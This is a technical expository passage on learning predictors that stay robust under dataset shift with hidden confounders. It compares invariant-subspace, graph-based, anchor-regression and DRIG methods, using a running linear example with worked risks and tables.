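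Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in linear models with zero-mean normal variables, a predictor based on a stable distribution of Y has the same mean squared error in every environment. The result does not apply to the invariant-subspace predictor, because P(Y | X1) is not stable. The converse is false, because the constant-risk predictor has the same error in every environment even though the distribution of Y given its prediction is not stable.

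### Why one labelled environment is not enough

Source labels alone do not identify the constant-risk predictor, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the variables are normal, and compare the running example with a rival model in which H does not affect Y directly:

Y = X1 + (b + 0.5)X2 + U′,

where U′ has variance 1.5. In the source, both models have regression coefficients of 1 and b + 0.5 and a residual variance of 1.5. They therefore produce exactly the same distribution of X and Y. But nothing confounds Y in the rival model, so its constant-risk predictor has coefficient b + 0.5 on X2, not b + 1. Unlabelled target data would not help to choose between them, because the equations for X are the same in both.

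Labels from two environments do help. Subtracting the formula for E_e[XY] in the source from the one in the target gives

E_T[XY] − E_S[XY] = (Σ_T − Σ_S)β°.

In the running example, the covariance of X2 and Y is 2b + 1 in the source and 10b + 9 in the target, and the variance of X2 is 2 and 10. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives

(8b + 8) / 8 = b + 1.

For X1, neither number changes, so the equation becomes 0 = 0. The method therefore identifies β° only in the directions that shifted. In this example, an ordinary regression can give the coefficient on X1, which is 1 in both environments.

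A developer with target labels could fit a model to the target directly. Differencing is useful when there are two labelled past environments and a third in which H may have shifted again by an unknown amount. It gives no protection against a shift in any component of H that did not vary between the first two. The estimate will also be poor if the two past environments are alike. If the variance of X2 had risen only from 2 to 2.2, the developer would be dividing by 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in the covariances by five.

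The meaning of the ratio depends on what changed. Suppose instead that H keeps its variance of 1 and the variance of the noise W2 rises from 1 to 9. The covariance of X2 and Y is then 2b + 1 in the source and 10b + 1 in the target, so the ratio is 8b/8 = b, the causal coefficient. In both cases the ratio gives the coefficient whose risk stays constant, but this is the causal effect only if the environment acts on the covariate itself.

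The same ambiguity affects an extension of invariant causal prediction to hidden variables. Peters and colleagues propose looking for coefficients a such that the residual Y − ⟨a, X⟩ has the same distribution in every environment, without requiring the residual to be independent of the covariates. They show that this can recover the causal coefficients when the environment changes X but not H.

If H shifts instead, the method can return the wrong cause. When b = 0, X1 causes Y and X2 does not. Then Y − X2 = X1 + U − W2, which has the same distribution in every environment, while subtracting any multiple of X1 from Y leaves H in the remainder. The subsets that pass are {X2} and {X1, X2}. Both contain X2 but only one contains X1, so the method would return X2 and omit X1. Using X2 would still be right for someone who wants constant risk under further shifts in H.

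### Reading stability from a causal graph

All these methods compare numbers from different environments. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) instead starts from a causal graph that the developer already knows. The developer marks an arrow as unstable if its mechanism might differ between environments. The mechanism can change by any amount.

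Under their criterion, the distribution of Y given a set of covariates is stable if the mechanism that produces Y is stable and no active path from the covariates to Y contains an unstable arrow. An active path is a route along which one variable carries information about another. A model blocks a path by using a variable in the middle of a chain or fork. A variable where two arrowheads meet blocks the path unless the model uses it or one of its effects.

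The running example fails the second condition. H is unobserved and acts directly on Y, so a shift in H changes the noise in Y. No choice of covariates fixes this, except for the coincidental cancellation at b = −1.

In their chest X-ray example, stability is possible. It comes from a model that diagnosed pneumonia accurately at the medical centre where researchers developed it, but much less accurately at similar centres. The model had learned to use stylistic features such as text, orientation and colouring, which depended on equipment and hospital policy. The graph has these arrows:

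- department → pneumonia
- department → style (unstable)
- pneumonia → image
- style → image

The department a patient visits is a hidden common cause of pneumonia and X-ray style. The distribution of departments stays the same and only the way each department takes X-rays changes, so the mechanism that produces pneumonia is stable.

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable distributions into three levels according to how precisely they remove unstable arrows. In an invented example to illustrate what each level retains, half of the patients are in intensive care, where 40% have pneumonia, and half are in a clinic, where 10% do. In the source, intensive care uses a portable scanner for 90% of its patients and the clinic uses one for 10%. In the target, intensive care uses one for 10% and the clinic for 90%. A shadow appears on the portable images of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of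 those without it.

An ordinary model uses both image and style. For a patient with a shadow on a portable image, the probability of pneumonia is 61% in the source environment and 28% in the target. The image has the same meaning in both, but the probability changes because use of the portable scanner is evidence that the patient is in intensive care in the source and in the clinic in the target.

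**Conditional distributions** use some of the covariates and ignore the rest. In this graph, the only stable choice is to ignore both the style and the image and predict 25% for everybody. Ignoring the style alone leaves the path from image through style and department to pneumonia active, because the image also shows the style. Ignoring both discards the stable information in the shadow along with the unstable information. If the hospital had recorded the department, the model could use all the covariates, and the probability would be 64% for the intensive-care patient and 23% for the clinic patient in both environments. Invariant causal prediction also works at this level.

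**Interventional distributions** describe what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, which removes every arrow into it. Setting the style removes the unstable arrow from department and leaves

P(pneumonia | image, do(style)) ∝ P(pneumonia) P(image | style, pneumonia).

Both factors on the right are stable. For the patient above, the result is 47% in both environments, so the model keeps the information that the shadow provides. But 47% is not the true frequency in either environment, and would be correct only in a hospital where department had no influence on style.

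**Counterfactual distributions** can remove one arrow into a variable and keep another. The original X-ray graph has only one arrow into style, so a counterfactual keeps nothing more than setting the style would. Suppose, though, that technicians also use the portable scanner for patients who are too ill to stand, which adds an arrow from pneumonia to style. Suppose also that this practice varies between hospitals, while the influence of department on style is stable. Setting the style would remove both arrows, but using the style this patient would have had without pneumonia removes only the unstable one. The model can then still use the information about the department from style.

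A developer can always estimate a conditional distribution by fitting a model to the source data, but hidden confounding sometimes makes it impossible to estimate an interventional distribution from those data. This problem does not arise in the X-ray graph, because a developer can estimate both factors from the source data. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proved in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) that their interventional method finds stable relationships in strictly more cases than methods limited to conditional distributions.

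Counterfactual distributions also require assumptions about the form of the equations, and even an experiment cannot test all of them. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) assumes linear equations, so the effect of a parent variable can be removed by subtraction when the variable is known. For example, if a scanner brightens every image by a fixed amount, a developer can estimate that amount and subtract it. The effect of pneumonia on style is harder to remove, because the model has to predict whether the patient has pneumonia.

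## When does a stable predictor do better in the new environment?

A predictor that ignores the directions a hidden common cause affects has the same best coefficients in every environment, but it loses any information about Y in those directions. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues work out when such a predictor has lower risk in the target environment than the predictor that is best in the source.

### The condition

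The target risk of any linear predictor has two parts. One is the risk of the target-best predictor, β_T, which is the lowest a linear predictor can reach. The other is a penalty for having different coefficients:

R_T(β) = R_T(β_T) + ⟨β − β_T, Σ_T(β − β_T)⟩.

The better of two predictors in the target is therefore the one whose coefficients are closer to β_T, with distance weighted by Σ_T, the second moment of the target's covariates.

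Proposition 3 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues applies this to the invariant-subspace predictor and the source-best predictor. Z and H must again push the covariates in perpendicular directions, and this time those directions together must also span the whole covariate space. Write V_e = Λ_e + τ²I for the second moment of the covariates along the directions of H, and δ_e = V_e⁻¹Λ_eγ for the bias that H adds to the best coefficients there. The invariant-subspace predictor has the lower target risk exactly when

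‖Δᵀβ\* + δ_T‖ < ‖δ_T − δ_S‖, where ‖v‖² = ⟨v, V_T v⟩.

The left-hand side contains the best coefficients for the target along the directions the invariant-subspace predictor omits, so it measures the signal the predictor discards. The right-hand side measures the concept shift, which is how far the best coefficients move between the source and the target. The invariant-subspace predictor does better in the target exactly when the concept shift is larger than the discarded signal.

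In the running example, the condition is

|b + 0.9| < |0.9 − 0.5|,

so the invariant-subspace predictor wins only if b lies between −1.3 and −0.5. Put another way, dropping X2 helps if its best coefficient in the target is closer to zero than to its best coefficient in the source. This happens when the shift takes the coefficient more than halfway to zero, or reverses its sign.

The next table shows one case inside this range, one outside it, and one in which H varies less in the target than in the source. Each arrow runs from the source to the target.

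| b | Variance of H | Best coefficient on X2 | Risk, source-best | Risk, invariant-subspace | Lowest possible target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 → 9 | −0.4 → 0 | 1.50 → 3.50 | 1.82 → 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 1 → 9 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 1.50 → 3.50 | 2.00 → 10.00 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 9 → 0.25 | 0.9 → 0.2 | 1.90 → 1.81 | 10.00 → 1.25 | 1.20 |

When b is −0.9, raising X2 lowers Y, but a high X2 is also a sign of a high H, which raises Y. In the target these two effects cancel, so X2 doesn't help predict Y, and no predictor does better than one that ignores it. The developer gives up 0.32 in the source and gains 1.60 in the target.

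When b is 0, X2 is useful only as a measurement of H, and it becomes more useful as H varies more. The source-best predictor therefore uses X2 too little in the target, but the invariant-subspace predictor does not use it at all, and its target risk is nearly three times as high.

In the last row, H hardly varies in the target, so X2 is mostly noise and the source-best predictor relies on it far too heavily. Dropping X2 works better in the target, but few developers would drop it based on the source data, because doing so raises the source risk from 1.9 to 10.

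### Is a large shift enough?

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues discuss the special case in which the omitted directions have no causal effect on Y, as when b is zero. They conclude that the invariant-subspace predictor strictly improves on the source-best one once the shift is large enough. With a single hidden cause, this is true only if H varies less in the target. Their condition reduces to

λ_T < τ²|λ_T − λ_S| / (τ² + λ_S),

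where λ_S and λ_T are the variances of H in the source and the target. If λ_T is the larger, the right-hand side is smaller than λ_T − λ_S, and so smaller than λ_T. The condition then fails however large the shift is. If λ_T is the smaller, the condition holds once λ_T falls below τ²λ_S / (2τ² + λ_S). In the running example this threshold is 1/3 for a source variance of 1, and 9/11 for a source variance of 9.

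The paper's next example, which is scalar, agrees with this calculation. When H varies more in the target, the invariant-subspace predictor does better only if the causal effect of the omitted covariate opposes the direct effect of H and its size falls within a limited range. In the running example, the range for b widens only to between −1.5 and −0.5 as the target variance grows without limit. Each extra unit of variance in H adds 0.25 to the risk of the source-best predictor and (1 + b)² to the risk of the invariant-subspace predictor. When b is zero, the invariant-subspace predictor's risk rises four times as fast, so its disadvantage grows with the shift.

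With several hidden causes, the remark can also hold when H varies more in the target. Suppose that X2 measures H1 and X3 measures H2, each with noise of variance 1, and that

Y = X1 + H1 − H2 + U.

H1 has variance 1 in the source and H2 has variance 9, so the source-best predictor is X1 + 0.5X2 − 0.9X3. In the target, a common shock of variance L raises or lowers H1 and H2 together. The shock cancels out of Y but not out of the prediction, because the two weights differ. The source-best predictor has a risk of 2.4 + 0.16L, while the invariant-subspace predictor, which uses only X1, has a risk of 11. The invariant-subspace predictor has the lower risk once L exceeds about 54, which is much larger than the source variances.

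A stable predictor's risk can still change a great deal. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that even a perfectly invariant subspace leaves a gap between the target risk and the source risk. In the running example the gap is 8(b + 1)², which is 0.08 for b = −0.9 and 8 for b = 0. The gap in the first row of the table is small because b is close to −1. A developer cannot count on this, because they cannot infer b from source labels.

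### A change in the proxy instead of the cause

H is the only thing that shifts in these cases. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that the better choice of covariates can depend on which variable changes. In their example,

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise,

where C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The developer observes C2 and X but not C1. X has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for C1, meaning that it carries information about the missing cause.

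Zuo and Wang compared a model that used only C2 with one that used both C2 and X. They generated new environments by shifting the mean of C1, adding noise to C2, or adding noise to X. Including X lowered the error as long as X's link to C1 held, but raised it once they had added enough noise to X.

When the models are fitted without any of these changes, the best predictor from both covariates is 1.5C2 + 0.5X, which has a risk of 1.5, compared with 2 for C2 alone. If the mean of C1 then moves by 4, the risks rise to 5.5 and 18, so the model with the proxy X is still much better. If X instead gains extra noise of variance v, the risk of the model with X becomes 1.5 + 0.25v while the risk of C2 alone stays at 2, so the model without X has the lower risk once v exceeds 2.

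The running example with b = 0 works in the same way, since X2 is a proxy for H. If the variance of the measurement noise W2 rises above 3 while the variance of H stays at 1, the invariant-subspace predictor does better than the source-best one. Zuo and Wang mention laboratory measurements, which are proxies for a patient's underlying condition and can become less reliable when measurement practices change. A developer has a good reason to drop the proxy if they expect that kind of change, but not if they expect the underlying condition to vary more.

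### When the discarded variable causes the response

Developers sometimes drop a variable only because its distribution will change, which can be a mistake if the variable is a cause of Y. Suppose the developer in the running example could observe H. A regression of Y on X1, X2 and H has coefficients 1, b and 1 in every environment, and its risk is always 1. Dropping H would bring back the source-best predictor, with a risk of 1.5 in the source and 3.5 in the target.

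*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in medical diagnosis. The task is to predict a disease Y from a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), when the developer also knows a patient characteristic V, such as age or body mass index. V affects both the disease and the measurement. Many published models use only X, and some methods also remove any trace of V from X.

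If the target differs only in the distribution of V, including V gives a stable predictor, because

P(Y | X, V) ∝ P(X | Y, V) P(Y | V),

and both factors on the right stay the same. P(Y | X) generally changes, since it averages over V.

In one simulation, a low value of X indicated disease when V was 1 and no disease when V was 0. V was 1 for 40% of patients in the source. As this share rose, a model that used only X became less accurate, and above 80% it did worse than random guessing. A model that used both X and V matched the best possible predictor throughout. An invariant-learning method, which learned a representation of X that was independent of V, was generally not robust either. In a second simulation, the disease influenced X much more strongly than V influenced the disease, and all the models performed about equally well.

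The advice changes if V and Y are associated only through a hidden common cause and the strength of that association shifts. In the simulation of this case, neither the model with V nor the model without it was robust. Blaas and colleagues point out that either can be better, depending on the parameters and the size of the shift. The invariant-learning method was slightly more robust than the model that used only X. So a developer has to know why age is associated with a disease before deciding whether to include age in the model.

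Blaas and colleagues also tested the idea on 21,837 ECG recordings by drawing test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. Adding age to the model brought only small and inconsistent gains, but it did not reduce the model's ability to rank patients by risk, as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

The same question arises for the European regions in Dharmakeerthi and colleagues' example, where urbanisation is both a covariate and a candidate for part of H. If urbanisation were the whole of H, a linear regression that included it would have stable coefficients, and dropping it would only lose information. However, urbanisation is below 2% in all the source regions and above 10% in all the target ones, so its coefficient would be hard to estimate from the source data.

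### Average risk and worst-case risk

Often the developer does not know which environment comes next. It is then necessary to decide what "better" means across a range of possible targets. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes two common criteria. The average-case criterion chooses the predictor f that minimises

E_{e∼Q}[R_e(f)],

where Q is a probability distribution over environments. The worst-case criterion minimises

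max_e R_e(f).

A quantile of the risk lies between them. For example, a developer might minimise the level that the risk stays at or below in 90% of environments.

These criteria can select different predictors in the running example. Suppose the variance λ of H in the target is 1 with probability 90% and 9 with probability 10%. A predictor with coefficient 1 on X1 and b + c on X2 has risk (1 − c)²λ + c² + 1. This risk is linear in λ, so its average depends on λ only through the mean, 1.8, and is smallest when c = 1.8/2.8.

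| Predictor | Coefficient on X2 | Average risk | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-best | b + 0.50 | 1.70 | 3.50 |
| Best on average | b + 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Best in the worst case | b + 0.90 | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| Constant-risk | b + 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The 90% quantile criterion would select the source-best predictor, because the large shift falls in the 10% of cases that the criterion leaves out. If the variance of H had no upper limit, only predictors with coefficient b + 1 on X2 would have finite worst-case risk.

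According to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), researchers who wanted good average performance used all the features, and those who wanted robustness used only features with a stable relationship to the response. The running example does not fit this division. If b is −0.9, the invariant-subspace predictor is the one in the third row of the table and has the lowest worst-case risk. If b is 0, the invariant-subspace predictor has a worst-case risk of 10 and an average risk of 2.8, and the source-best predictor beats it on both criteria. Stable coefficients protect against the worst case only if the remaining risk is also controlled.

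### Constant error and growing regret

In the linear, normal setting of Subbaswamy and colleagues, a predictor based on a stable distribution of Y has the same error in every environment. That error is the conditional variance of Y given the features the predictor uses. With normal variables, this variance is the same for all feature values, so it stays constant as long as the conditional distribution does.

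The argument fails when an unobserved H acts directly on Y, because a shift in H then generally changes the conditional variance. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) weakens the stability requirement to handle shifts in the mechanism that produces Y. It splits the conditional distribution of Y into a part that stays the same and a part that depends on the environment. In its simulations of such shifts, the resulting classifiers did better than both ordinary classifiers and methods that require full invariance.

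A stable predictor's error can be constant across environments and still be high. Subbaswamy and colleagues define a predictor's regret as the difference between its error and the lowest error possible in the same environment. If the unstable arrows have strength zero, the best stable predictor has no regret, because the unstable associations contain no useful information. If the best predictor for each environment does use a particular unstable arrow, its error approaches zero as that arrow's strength grows without limit. The stable predictor's error does not change, so its regret approaches its entire error.

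A simple invented example shows both sides of this. Let Y have variance 1, and let a test result be

S = gY + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and g depends on the laboratory. A stable predictor ignores S and always has a risk of 1. A developer who trains where g = 5 gives S a weight of 5/26, or about 0.19, and gets a risk of 0.04. This predictor beats the stable one wherever g is between about 0.1 and 10.3. If the sign of g reverses to −5, however, its risk is 3.88.

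Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a somewhat larger model, where Y affects a covariate X and X affects a second covariate. The strength of Y's effect on X varies between environments and was again 5 in training. The stable predictor uses the second covariate after subtracting the effect of X. The unstable predictor, which uses both covariates unadjusted, had lower error for an interval of strengths around 5, but its error rose rapidly outside that interval.

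### Putting a prior on the size of the shift

Whether to use the unstable association then depends on how likely the target is to fall inside that interval. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest placing a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the developer's expectations, over the possible environments. Their procedure starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable features back one at a time:

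1. Draw many possible environments from the prior.
2. For each feature left out so far, calculate the average error across these environments if the model included it.
3. Add the feature that lowers the average error most, and repeat until no addition lowers it.

They tested this on the same model. The prior for the unstable strength was a normal distribution centred on its source value, and they increased the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 4 in 50 steps. For each prior they drew 1,000 environments and compared the stable, unstable and stepwise predictors.

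The unstable predictor had lower average regret than the stable one as long as the prior's standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its maximum error was worse for every prior that Subbaswamy and colleagues tried. The stepwise predictor chooses by average error, so it had the same poor maximum error until the standard deviation reached about 3.3. They conclude that using only stable information is preferable when the worst case is the concern or the possible environments vary widely.

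The thresholds of 3.1 and 3.3 are specific to this model. In the test-result example, if g has mean 5 and standard deviation σ, the predictor trained at g = 5 has an average risk of about 0.038 + 0.037σ², so it has a lower average risk than the stable predictor until σ reaches about 5.1. The maximum error in the simulation is the largest among 1,000 draws, and it would tend to rise with more draws because a normal prior has no upper limit.

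*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that its invariant predictor is optimal in an adversarial setting, where an opponent may choose the test environment. The invariant predictor can also do better on average. In one example, some coefficients vary randomly between environments. When those coefficients are centred on zero, the invariant predictor has a lower squared error, averaged over new environments, than a regression on pooled data from all the training environments.

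The test-result example suggests why the centre matters. If the predictor gives S a weight a, and g has mean m and standard deviation σ, the average risk is

1 − 2am + a²(m² + σ² + 1).

With m = 0, any nonzero weight increases the average risk, because a positive S is as likely to indicate a low Y as a high one. Any association in the training environments is then an accident. With any other mean, some nonzero weight lowers the average risk, however large σ is. For m = 5 and σ = 10, the weight learned at g = 5 gives an average risk of about 3.74, compared with 1 for the stable predictor, which ignores S. A weight of about 0.04 gives 0.80. A developer who only chooses between keeping a feature at its source weight and dropping it would miss the smaller weight that does better than both.

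### One target and a few labels

Robustness over a range of environments matters less when the target is fixed and the developer has some labels from it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* studies this case for linear regression. It evaluates predictors by their risk in that one target, where a predictor designed for the worst case may be needlessly conservative.

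Several stable predictors may also be available, and they can differ greatly in accuracy. In the paper's simplified example, the task is to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and one of the symptoms shifts between populations with different skin tones. The causes alone give a stable predictor. If the other symptom does not shift, adding it to the causes gives another stable predictor, which could have a lower risk. The developer does not know whether that symptom shifts, so they have two candidates to compare.

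A small labelled sample from the target can identify the better candidate if the candidates' risks are far enough apart. The paper proves that, with enough source data and some control over the covariate shift, a margin of order log(M)/n between the risks is sufficient for M candidates and n target labels. It also proves that no method can reliably choose correctly with a smaller margin, even with unlimited source data. Halving the margin therefore roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Ordinary cross-validation may in general require a margin of order 1/√n, so that halving the margin quadruples the number.

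The paper shows that large structural shifts produce large margins in linear causal models. In the running example, the invariant-subspace predictor has the lower target risk by 1.6 when b is −0.9, and the source-best predictor has the lower target risk by 6.5 when b is 0. A modest number of labels should be enough to identify the better predictor in both cases.

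## How can a model be set between prediction and stability?

Several methods have an adjustable setting that lets developers choose from a range of predictors between the source-best one and a fully stable one. These methods need labelled training data from conditions that differ in some recorded way, because they use those differences to estimate what might change next.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method for linear models that relies on an observed variable called an anchor. The anchor records a source of variation in the training data, such as the date, hospital or experimental batch. It may affect X, Y and H, but they must not affect it. The developer uses it in training but not as a predictor, often because it will be missing or useless in the target. For example, a model cannot learn a separate effect for a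 date that has not happened yet.

For any candidate coefficients β, the method does the following:

1. Compute the residual Y − ⟨β, X⟩ for every training case.
2. Regress the residual on the anchor. This splits it into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder.
3. Add up the mean squares of the two parts, giving the explained part a weight of k.

It then chooses the β that minimises this sum,

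E[(remainder)²] + k E[(explained part)²].

The two parts are uncorrelated, so with k = 1 the sum is the ordinary mean squared error and the method is least squares. With k = 0 the explained part drops out, which is equivalent to removing the anchor's linear effect from X and Y before the regression. Increasing k weakens the association between the residual and the anchor but raises the error in the source. As k grows, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard form of instrumental-variable regression, if that has a unique solution. If several sets of coefficients remove the association completely, the limit is the set with the lowest source risk.

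The developer multiplies the anchor-explained part of each covariate and of the response by √k, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs a single ordinary least-squares regression. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that an equivalent family of estimators had existed for decades, used mainly to reduce the variance of two-stage least squares.

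Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the anchor A is a valid instrument. A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The fitted coefficient on X is 1 + 2/(k + 2). It is 2 for k = 0, about 1.67 for least squares, and approaches the causal effect of 1 as k grows. Now suppose that A is always 1.8 in the target. The risk there is 6.24 for k = 0, 4.66 for least squares and 5.00 for the causal effect. With k = 3.24, the coefficient is 1.38 and the risk is 4.24, which is lower than all three.

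### What the weight guarantees

The value 3.24 is the square of 1.8, and a theorem in *Anchor regression* explains why it works. In a linear causal model, the sum that the method minimises equals β's highest risk under a certain set of shifts. These shifts push the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, and their squared size is at most k times the anchor's mean square effect in the training data. Each choice of k therefore gives the β with the lowest worst-case risk over shifts up to that size.

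The proof is short when there is one anchor. The residual has the form

Y − ⟨β, X⟩ = sA + R,

where the number s depends on β, and R has mean zero and is independent of A. If the target fixes the anchor at a value a, the risk is s²a² + E[R²]. The largest value of a² in the permitted set is kE[A²], so the highest risk is

k s²E[A²] + E[R²],

which is the sum that the method minimises. The calculation is the same if A varies in the target, as long as its mean square is at most k times what it was in training.

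The anchor does not have to be an instrument for the proof to hold; it may also affect Y directly or act through H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues stress this as an advantage over instrumental-variable regression, although the coefficients may no longer have a causal meaning when the anchor is not an instrument.

### The running example with H as the anchor

Suppose that the developer recorded H in the source but will not have it in the target. (If H were available in both, it would be better to use it as a predictor.) With a coefficient of 1 on X1 and b + c on X2, the residual is

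(1 − c)H + (U − cW2).

The anchor explains the first term, so the method minimises

k(1 − c)² + c² + 1,

which gives c = k/(k + 1).

| Weight k | Coefficient on X2 | Risk in the source | Risk in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 2.000 | 10.000 |
| 1 | b + 0.50 | 1.500 | 3.500 |
| 3 | b + 0.75 | 1.625 | 2.125 |
| 9 | b + 0.90 | 1.820 | 1.900 |
| Unlimited | b + 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The best weight for this target is 9, the ratio of the variance of H in the target to its variance in the source. With k = 9, the method minimises exactly the target risk. The developer can find this predictor without knowing b or having any labels from the target.

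An unlimited weight gives the constant-risk predictor rather than the causal coefficients, because H acts on Y directly and so is not a valid instrument. The causal coefficients appear at k = 0 and have the highest target risk in the table. In the earlier example with a valid instrument, they were the limit for large k. A developer therefore needs to know the anchor's role to estimate causal effects, but not to protect against further shifts in the anchor.

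Rothenhäusler and colleagues also suggest comparing the coefficients for k = 0 with those for an unlimited k. If the two sets agree, every k gives the same coefficients. Under mild conditions, the risk is then also the same for any shift in the anchors' directions, and there is no trade-off. If the anchors also affect every covariate and no associations cancel by coincidence, the coefficients are causal effects and there is no hidden common cause. In the running example, the two coefficients on X2 are b and b + 1, so this check would reveal the confounding.

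### Choosing the weight

A developer needs to know which variable will change and by how much. In the running example, someone who knows which variable will change but not by how much should probably guess high. If the variance of H stays at 1, choosing k = 9 instead of k = 1 raises the risk by 0.32, and even an unlimited k raises it by only 0.5. If the variance rises to 100, the risk is 26.25 for k = 1, compared with 2.81 for k = 9 and 2 for an unlimited k.

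A high k can make predictions worse if the anchor does not record what will change. In the example with a valid instrument, suppose A behaves as before in the target but the variance of H rises from 1 to 9. The risk is then 12 for k = 0, 17.9 for least squares and 37 for an unlimited k. No value of k gives the best coefficient, which is about 2.64. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found that when H shifted, predictions based on the causal effect were worse than those from anchor regression with k = 0, 1 or 5, whatever the size of the shift.

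When the variables are normal, k also corresponds to a quantile. Setting k to 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, minimises the level that the mean squared error at a given anchor value stays below for 95% of anchor values. That 95%, however, refers to anchor values in the training data. In the running example, H² is below 3.84 in 95% of source cases but only about 49% of target cases.

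Real data may not follow this formula closely. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best k was about 2, compared with 2.7 from the formula, and the error was about 10% lower than with least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best k was about 0.35, while the formula gives almost zero. They chose these values on the same held-out data they used to measure the improvement, so the 10% figure is probably slightly too high.

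They recommend cross-validation instead. The developer holds out whole days, so that no day appears in both the training and the test data, then chooses a quantile of the error on the held-out days and picks the k that makes it lowest. This relies on the usual assumption of domain generalisation, so it doesn't help the developer prepare for a shift several times larger than any in the data.

### Environments that differ in variance

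Often nobody has measured H, and the only available anchor is a label for the environment. This anchor explains only the average residual in each environment. In the running example, H has mean zero in every environment, so these averages are zero for the predictors considered here. Anchor regression therefore gives the same answer as least squares on the pooled data, whatever the value of k.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed a method that also uses differences in variance. It is called DRIG, for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients", and it minimises

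R_0(β) + k Σ_e w_e [R_e(β) − R_0(β)].

R_0 is the risk in the training environment where β has the lowest risk, and the weights w_e add up to 1. With k = 0, the method fits only the environment with the lowest risk. With k = 1, it is least squares on the pooled data, with each environment weighted by w_e. A larger k penalises coefficients whose risk is much higher in some environments than in others.

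Suppose that the developer has labelled data from two environments, in which H has variance 1 and 3, and weights them equally. For a predictor with coefficients 1 and b + c, the objective is

(1 − c)²(1 + k) + c² + 1.

This is the risk when H has variance 1 + k, so k = 8 gives the best predictor for a target variance of 9. The next table compares it with other ways of using the same data, including group DRO, which minimizes risk in the worst training environment.

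| Method | Coefficient on X2 | Risk in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | b + 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Anchor regression on the environment label, any k | b + 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Group DRO | b + 0.75 | 2.13 |
| DRIG, k = 8 | b + 0.90 | 1.90 |

Group DRO does fairly well, but it has no setting that would prepare it for a variance above 3. Shen and colleagues make the general point that group DRO cannot protect against shifts larger than those in the training data.

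As k grows without limit, DRIG's solution with two environments converges to an existing estimator, the causal Dantzig. In the running example, this estimator divides the change in covariance by the change in variance, which gives b + 1. Using a moderate k is less demanding because it never requires dividing by a small difference between two similar environments.

DRIG's guarantee resembles that of anchor regression. DRIG is optimal against any noise whose second moments are no larger than those in the least noisy environment plus k times the average increase over them. The average weights each training environment by w_e, including the least noisy one, where the increase is zero. The noise may enter through X, Y or H. The result assumes that one environment has the smallest second moments in every direction, although a weaker version is enough. If the environments differ only in their means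 and one has an anchor value of zero, DRIG and anchor regression give the same coefficients.

In one simulation, Shen and colleagues shifted the response as well as the covariate. The causal coefficient's error grew with the size of the shift, and DRIG did much better than the other methods. But the test shifts differed from the training shift only in size, which is the case the theorem covers.

The developer still has to choose k. Shen and colleagues say that this takes knowledge of the field when there are no data from the target. If some target data are available, the developer can use them to set k.

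### Shifts in new directions

Neither method protects against changes in directions that never varied in training. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out how well any method could do in that case. They assume that environments shift the covariates directly while the hidden common cause keeps the same distribution, so their results do not apply to the running example, but a variant of it fits their model.

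In this variant, H always has variance 1 and b is 0.5. The training environments shift X1 but not X2, and the target also adds an independent shift with mean square m to X2. In training, the best coefficient on X2 is 1, the sum of a causal effect of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. Because the anchor never shifts X2, anchor regression gives the same coefficient of 1 as least squares for every k.

If the coefficient on X1 is 1 and the coefficient on X2 is p, the target risk is

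m(p − b)² + 2(p − 1)² + 1.5.

The developer cannot compute this, because the training data do not reveal b. A different causal effect with a different amount of confounding would produce the same data. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the size of the causal coefficients, and minimise the highest risk over all the values that fit the training data. If the developer knows only that b lies between −1 and 1, the highest possible risk is

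m(|p| + 1)² + 2(p − 1)² + 1.5.

The best p is 1 when m = 0, 1/3 when m = 1, and 0 when m is 2 or more, at which point the predictor does not use X2. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that when shifts in new directions are large, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk does not use those directions. Its worst-case risk still grows in proportion to m, because Y itself changes by an amount the developer cannot predict.

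For m = 9, the worst-case risk is 12.5 when p = 0 and 37.5 when p = 1. But b is actually 0.5, and the true risks are 5.75 and 3.75, so least squares (p = 1) does better here. Ignoring X2 (p = 0) protects the developer against other values of b, but in this case it raises the true risk by 2. The protection also depends on the limit for b, which has to come from outside the data.

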